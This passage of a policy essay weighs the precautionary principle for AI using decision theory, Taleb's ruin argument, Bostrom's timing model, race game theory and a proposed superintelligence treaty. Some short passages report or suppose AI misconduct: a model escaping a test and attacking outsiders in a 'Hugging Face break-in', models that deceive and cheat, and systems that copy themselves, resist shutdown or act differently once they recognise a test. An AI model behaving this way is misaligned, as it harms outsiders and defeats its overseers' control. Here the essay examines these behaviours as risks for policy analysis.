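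Enforcement would be harder still. The researchers chose human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that hear complaints, but those bodies have little power over the United States and China, which build most frontier models. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty protecting the right to life but does not let individuals bring complaints under it, and China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. Customary law also binds both countries to respect the right to life, but a victim would still need a court with the power to hear the case. It would be more realistic to sue a European government for failing to supervise AI within its own borders.

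## Does the principle justify restricting AI?

Even where the law lets a government take precautions against AI, someone has to decide whether a particular restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when the outcome is unknown, and precaution looks far more reasonable under some than under others.

### Three rules for an uncertain choice

Suppose a government must either let a company deploy a powerful new system now or make it wait until researchers understand the system better. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. If the system is safe, waiting scores slightly lower because people get the benefits later. If it is unsafe, waiting avoids a catastrophe.

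| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | +10 | +6 |
| The system is unsafe | −1,000 | 0 |
| *Worst result* | −1,000 | 0 |
| *Largest regret* | 1,000 | 4 |
| Extra possibility: waiting leads to disaster | +10 | −1,000 |
| *Worst result with the extra possibility* | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| *Largest regret with the extra possibility* | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the higher expected value, which means multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. Leaving aside the extra possibility for now, let *p* be the chance that the system is unsafe:

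deploy now = 10(1 − p) − 1,000p

wait = 6(1 − p)

Deploying comes out ahead only if *p* is below about 0.4%, or one in 250.

A government that follows the maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is waiting. Under minimax regret, it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances. Making a safe system wait produces 4 points of regret and deploying an unsafe one produces 1,000, so the government would again wait. Neither rule uses *p*, so the result is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a billion.

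Ignoring probabilities is easier to defend when there are no useful estimates of them. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who warned of probability neglect, discusses this situation in *‘We simply do not know’*, using an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone may be little more useful.

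Sometimes a rough range of probabilities is enough to compare expected values, though. If experts agreed only that the chance of catastrophe was between 1% and 50%, waiting would have the higher expected value at every point in that range. Critics of AI need maximin only if they cannot put a lower limit on that chance.

### When waiting is dangerous too

If waiting could also lead to a disaster the system would have prevented, such as a pandemic, the worst result of either choice is −1,000, and maximin no longer favours either. Minimax regret now favours deploying, because its largest possible regret is 1,000, compared with 1,010 for waiting, but a small change in the invented scores would reverse that. Under expected value, waiting is better only if the chance that deploying causes a disaster exceeds the chance that waiting leads to one by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

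Sunstein's best-known objection to precaution, from *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that the strong version of the principle fails because "it leads in no direction at all". If a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it cannot approve a new diagnostic system, which could miss a cancer. But it cannot block the system either, because doctors working without it could also miss a cancer.

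Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They feel a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, trust what seems natural, and remember vivid dangers better than familiar ones. They also tend to forget that regulations have side effects. Someone who has just watched a video of a robotaxi crash, for example, may not think about the crashes that human drivers cause.

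This objection is strong against the Wingspread wording, which applies to any threat of harm, but has little force against the Rio wording, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Critics say this weaker wording is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these two complaints together the "dilemma objection", which holds that the principle is either incoherent or empty.

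Steel explains that ignoring threats below some minimum standard of evidence isn't enough to repair the principle, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the standard too. In that case, the principle still forbids both taking the precaution and forgoing it.

### Gardiner's and Steel's repairs

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend maximin by limiting when it applies. He imagines a choice between two options. The first will either give you $100 or get you shot. The second will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, the second is plainly better, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

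Gardiner took three of his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. Under these conditions, the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about what the risky option might add, and could not accept its worst result. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The first two rows of the table roughly fit all four conditions if nobody knows *p*, since waiting gives up only 4 points.

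Sunstein replies that real decisions about AI rarely look like this, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income. Steel similarly argues that Gardiner's conditions make the choice so easy that several other rules lead to the same choice as maximin, so the example can't show which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices. Another reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution*, questions whether any single decision rule could capture what careful people do.

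In *Maximin*, Sunstein says that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators but can be attractive, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In that case, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may well support the same precaution.

Steel proposes to repair the principle by making precaution proportionate, which he defines with two tests. The first, consistency, is that a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if it doesn't also rule that precaution out. The second, efficiency, is that a government should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

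Suppose the rule is to avoid anything that could cause a disaster. With the extra possibility in the table, this rule counts against both deploying and waiting, so it fails the consistency test. A government could instead require scientific evidence of the danger. If it had such evidence that deploying was dangerous but only a guess that waiting was, this stricter rule could consistently support waiting. If the evidence was equally good on both sides, precaution would not settle the matter and the government would have to compare probabilities.

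Steel's tests allow some restrictions on AI and exclude others. A government couldn't use precaution to justify bombing a rival's data centres, for example, if there was equally good evidence that the attack might start a nuclear war. The efficiency test also requires supporters of a ban to explain why licensing or outside inspection would not be enough.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule but apply it to far fewer cases. They distinguish local harm from "ruin", which is irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. A gambler can keep playing after losing some money, but not after losing all of it. Where an action might cause ruin, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

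Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. A society that keeps accepting such risks is almost certain to be ruined eventually, even though each one may look reasonable by itself.

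Frontier AI could follow this pattern if every new generation of models carried some risk of extinction. At a constant 1% per generation, the cumulative risk would reach 39% after 50 generations. If developers instead halved the risk with each generation, the total would stay below 2% however many generations followed. The argument is therefore strongest against companies that make their models more capable without making them correspondingly safer.

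Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This reasoning runs into trouble when restricting AI and allowing it both carry such a chance. Superintelligence might destroy humanity, but it might also prevent an engineered pandemic that would have done so. A government can't choose between two infinite harms by comparing their size, so it needs to know which is more likely.

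The examples Taleb and his co-authors chose show that applying the principle depends heavily on what counts as ruin. They thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle nuclear power in small quantities, because the damage would be local and scientists had studied it thoroughly. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed. Elster, by contrast, had recommended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. A superintelligent system that could copy itself across the internet fits Taleb's definition better than modified crops do, but the crops show that a danger can meet the definition and still not materialise.

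### Would waiting cost more lives than it saves?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of extinction from AI, has since argued against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. He thinks calling it Russian roulette wrongly implies that people would be safe if they didn't play.

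His simplest calculation considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

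That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Both calculations use expected value, but Bostrom's threshold is far from the table's 0.4% because he assumes a different balance of gains and losses. In the table, the loss from catastrophe is 250 times the possible gain from deploying early, whereas Bostrom's patients stand to lose 40 years and gain 1,360. People who disagree about slowing AI may therefore disagree more about how good success would be than about how much risk to accept.

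Bostrom then asks how long to wait if research makes the launch safer over time. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety improves very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The delay is longer if he gives less weight to distant years, or assumes that people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, then in his model it is best never to launch.

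Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. So he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of the model, developers keep testing the system during the pause and launch sooner if it passes. His argument is therefore compatible with strict controls on release, but it counts against a long halt to development.

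The timing results probably understate how long people should wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. For a short delay, the model therefore overstates deaths from waiting about threefold. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year's research is worthwhile at the model's death rate only if it cuts that risk by about 2 percentage points. At the real death rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough.

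The assumption of a 1,400-year life is also at least as speculative as the fear of extinction. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than young people with comfortable lives.

Leaving out future generations matters even more. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that factors he had not covered would affect which timeline was best overall. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and doubts his chances of reaching 65, called accelerating AI in present circumstances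 "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

### What if rivals don't stop?

The most common practical objection is that a country that stops developing AI will lose to others that continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

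*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test whether racing is in each country's interest. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. A country that pauses takes no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything. If control is lost, both countries lose the amount *C*.

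In Tan's model of a race, a worse catastrophe gave neither country a reason to stop, because the AI was equally dangerous whoever deployed it. Here pausing makes a country's own AI safer, so a larger *C* makes pausing more attractive. For two evenly matched countries, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | *C* needed for both to pause if each trusts the other | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
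|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Above 8.9 times, both pause. In between, each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described much the same position in January 2026. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

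A country with a big lead may prefer to pause, while the country behind may see a chance to overtake it and race to do so. A moratorium would then be hardest to maintain when the leader most wanted one.

The model shows that racing isn't always in a country's interest, but it doesn't show that a moratorium is close. Roussel and colleagues chose its 15% risk based on surveys in which researchers' answers varied widely. If a government believed that racing carried a 1.5% risk and gave the same head start, *C* would have to be about 25 before even two evenly matched countries that trusted each other would pause. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes the danger completely.

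Seven researchers argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing petitions, polls and new safety institutes. One of their examples is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

Winning the race might not make a country safe either. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that the scientists who built the atomic bomb knew a working weapon would mainly endanger its target, but a superintelligence that worked as designed could still turn on its makers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China might start a preventive war before the United States built a superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. These are good reasons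 to want an agreement, but weaker reasons for a country to stop alone while others continue.

### Speculative harms, lost innovation and protected incumbents

Many opponents of precaution say that it gives up real benefits to avoid imaginary dangers. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, that the precautionary principle holds back AI. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments let new technologies proceed and add safeguards where problems appear. AEI warned that a moratorium would "delay innovation" and "empower bureaucracies".

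ITIF's approach works well for products whose mistakes are small and fixable, and most AI products are like that. But it depends on being able to correct the problem afterwards, so it cannot simply be extended to a loss of control.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars on all sides, including defenders of precaution, want the threat to be a realistic possibility. Whether AI catastrophe qualifies is a matter of judgement. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Those are opinions about something that has never happened, from researchers with no record of successful predictions of this kind. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence for part of the danger, since it showed that models can get out of a test and attack outsiders, but not that a model could defeat humanity's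 attempts to stop it.

Analysts can also go wrong by counting only the dangers they can describe. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose adding an unnamed outcome to the list of possible outcomes and giving it a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. The decision-maker needs only a rough idea of how much worse this outcome would make one choice than the other, and doesn't have to know what it would be.

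Suppose that, judged by the known outcomes, deploying a system looks 4 points better than waiting, but an unpleasant surprise would make it at least 100 points worse. Waiting is then the better choice if the surprise gets a weight above 0.04. This calculation makes the case for precaution explicit and keeps its strength finite. It doesn't determine what the weight should be, and a supporter of AI could fairly answer that surprises can also be good.

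Precautionary rules may also protect large companies from competition. A €5 million safety assessment would take half the annual sales of a company that sells €10 million a year, but about 0.01% of the sales of one that sells €40 billion. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does for its main duties.

Exemptions would not stop a halt to training from favoring today's leading AI companies. If companies could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a rival, the leaders would have a protected market until the halt ended. A government could regulate their prices or make them share access, but that would add to the bureaucracy that AEI dislikes.

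### What a halt would involve

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on developers to take a six-month pause from training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk launched an AI company of his own a few months later. The letter didn't set a safety standard for resuming, so developers could have waited six months and started again without solving any safety problems.

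The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Like the Wingspread wording, this puts the whole burden of proof on developers, but it applies only to one technology, which doesn't yet exist.

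Neither condition is easy to test, because the Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would measure public support. The first condition may also be hard to meet under a prohibition if Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most from a finished system. Supporters can answer that researchers already have plenty to work on, since today's models deceive and cheat, and that researchers shouldn't have to build a dangerous system to find out whether it is dangerous. The second condition concerns consent more than risk, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe.

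The most detailed plan for such a prohibition comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

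- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold in SB 53.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power greater than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.

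The treaty sets a low chip limit to slow down cheating. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would look for larger groups by tracking chip sales and electricity use, and by relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the treaty has to restrict research as well as chips.

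Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, losing the American lead, burdening industry, risking leaks of secrets during inspections and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. It might have to last for decades. They estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up. Even a deal between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

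Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, is more hopeful about a superintelligence treaty and cites the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those precedents are encouraging, but they required states to give up or reduce weapons they already understood, not a technology that might make them rich. Syria also used chemical weapons after joining the convention. Cheating on a superintelligence treaty could do far more harm, because a single violation might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

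A badly designed pause could increase the danger. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), Bostrom warns that it could drive development underground or into military hands, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is more explosive afterwards. The draft treaty tries to prevent secret development and the build-up of computing power by monitoring chips. By Steel's efficiency test, its supporters must also show that a less burdensome measure, such as the licensed testing and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, would not work. Scher and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because regulators, like companies, don't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Their case for a ban is much weaker if evaluators could recognise a dangerous model in time.

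### A robotaxi and a superintelligence

A person can welcome robotaxis and want to prohibit superintelligence without contradiction, because the decision to allow robotaxis can be reversed. California can order a company's cars off the road, as it did with Cruise. That doesn't undo the injuries the cars have already caused, but it ends the danger from them that day. An order to withdraw a superintelligent system might achieve nothing if the system had copied itself beyond its developers' control and could resist attempts to switch it off.

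Regulators can also test a robotaxi at little risk. They can start with a few cars, each with a person at the wheel, and compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The most important test of a superintelligence is whether it would take control if it could, and failing that test would mean that it had taken control. Developers can test weaker models or keep a strong one in isolation, but a system that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

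The scale of a mistake differs just as much. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Average human drivers would be involved in roughly 2.5 deaths over that distance. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers and nobody noticed for a year, another two or three people would die. Even a faulty update that affected every car at once could hurt only people on or near the roads where they drive. Sunstein's objection is strong here, because keeping a safer car off the road also injures people, and regulators have enough data to compare the two risks. Precaution is still useful for a new company with no record, but it should mean small fleets and close reporting.

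The case for requiring proof of safety beforehand is much stronger for superintelligence. The harm could be irreversible and worldwide, and evidence from accidents might come too late. The case still depends on whether the threat is realistic, whether rivals would comply with a halt, and whether delay would cause a comparable disaster.

Most AI falls between these two examples, and the same system can move from one towards the other. A hospital can switch off a chatbot that drafts its letters, so a trial on a few wards is enough precaution. If a developer gives the same underlying model internet access and hacking tools and loosens its safeguards, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, the developer has reason to prove first that the model cannot escape.
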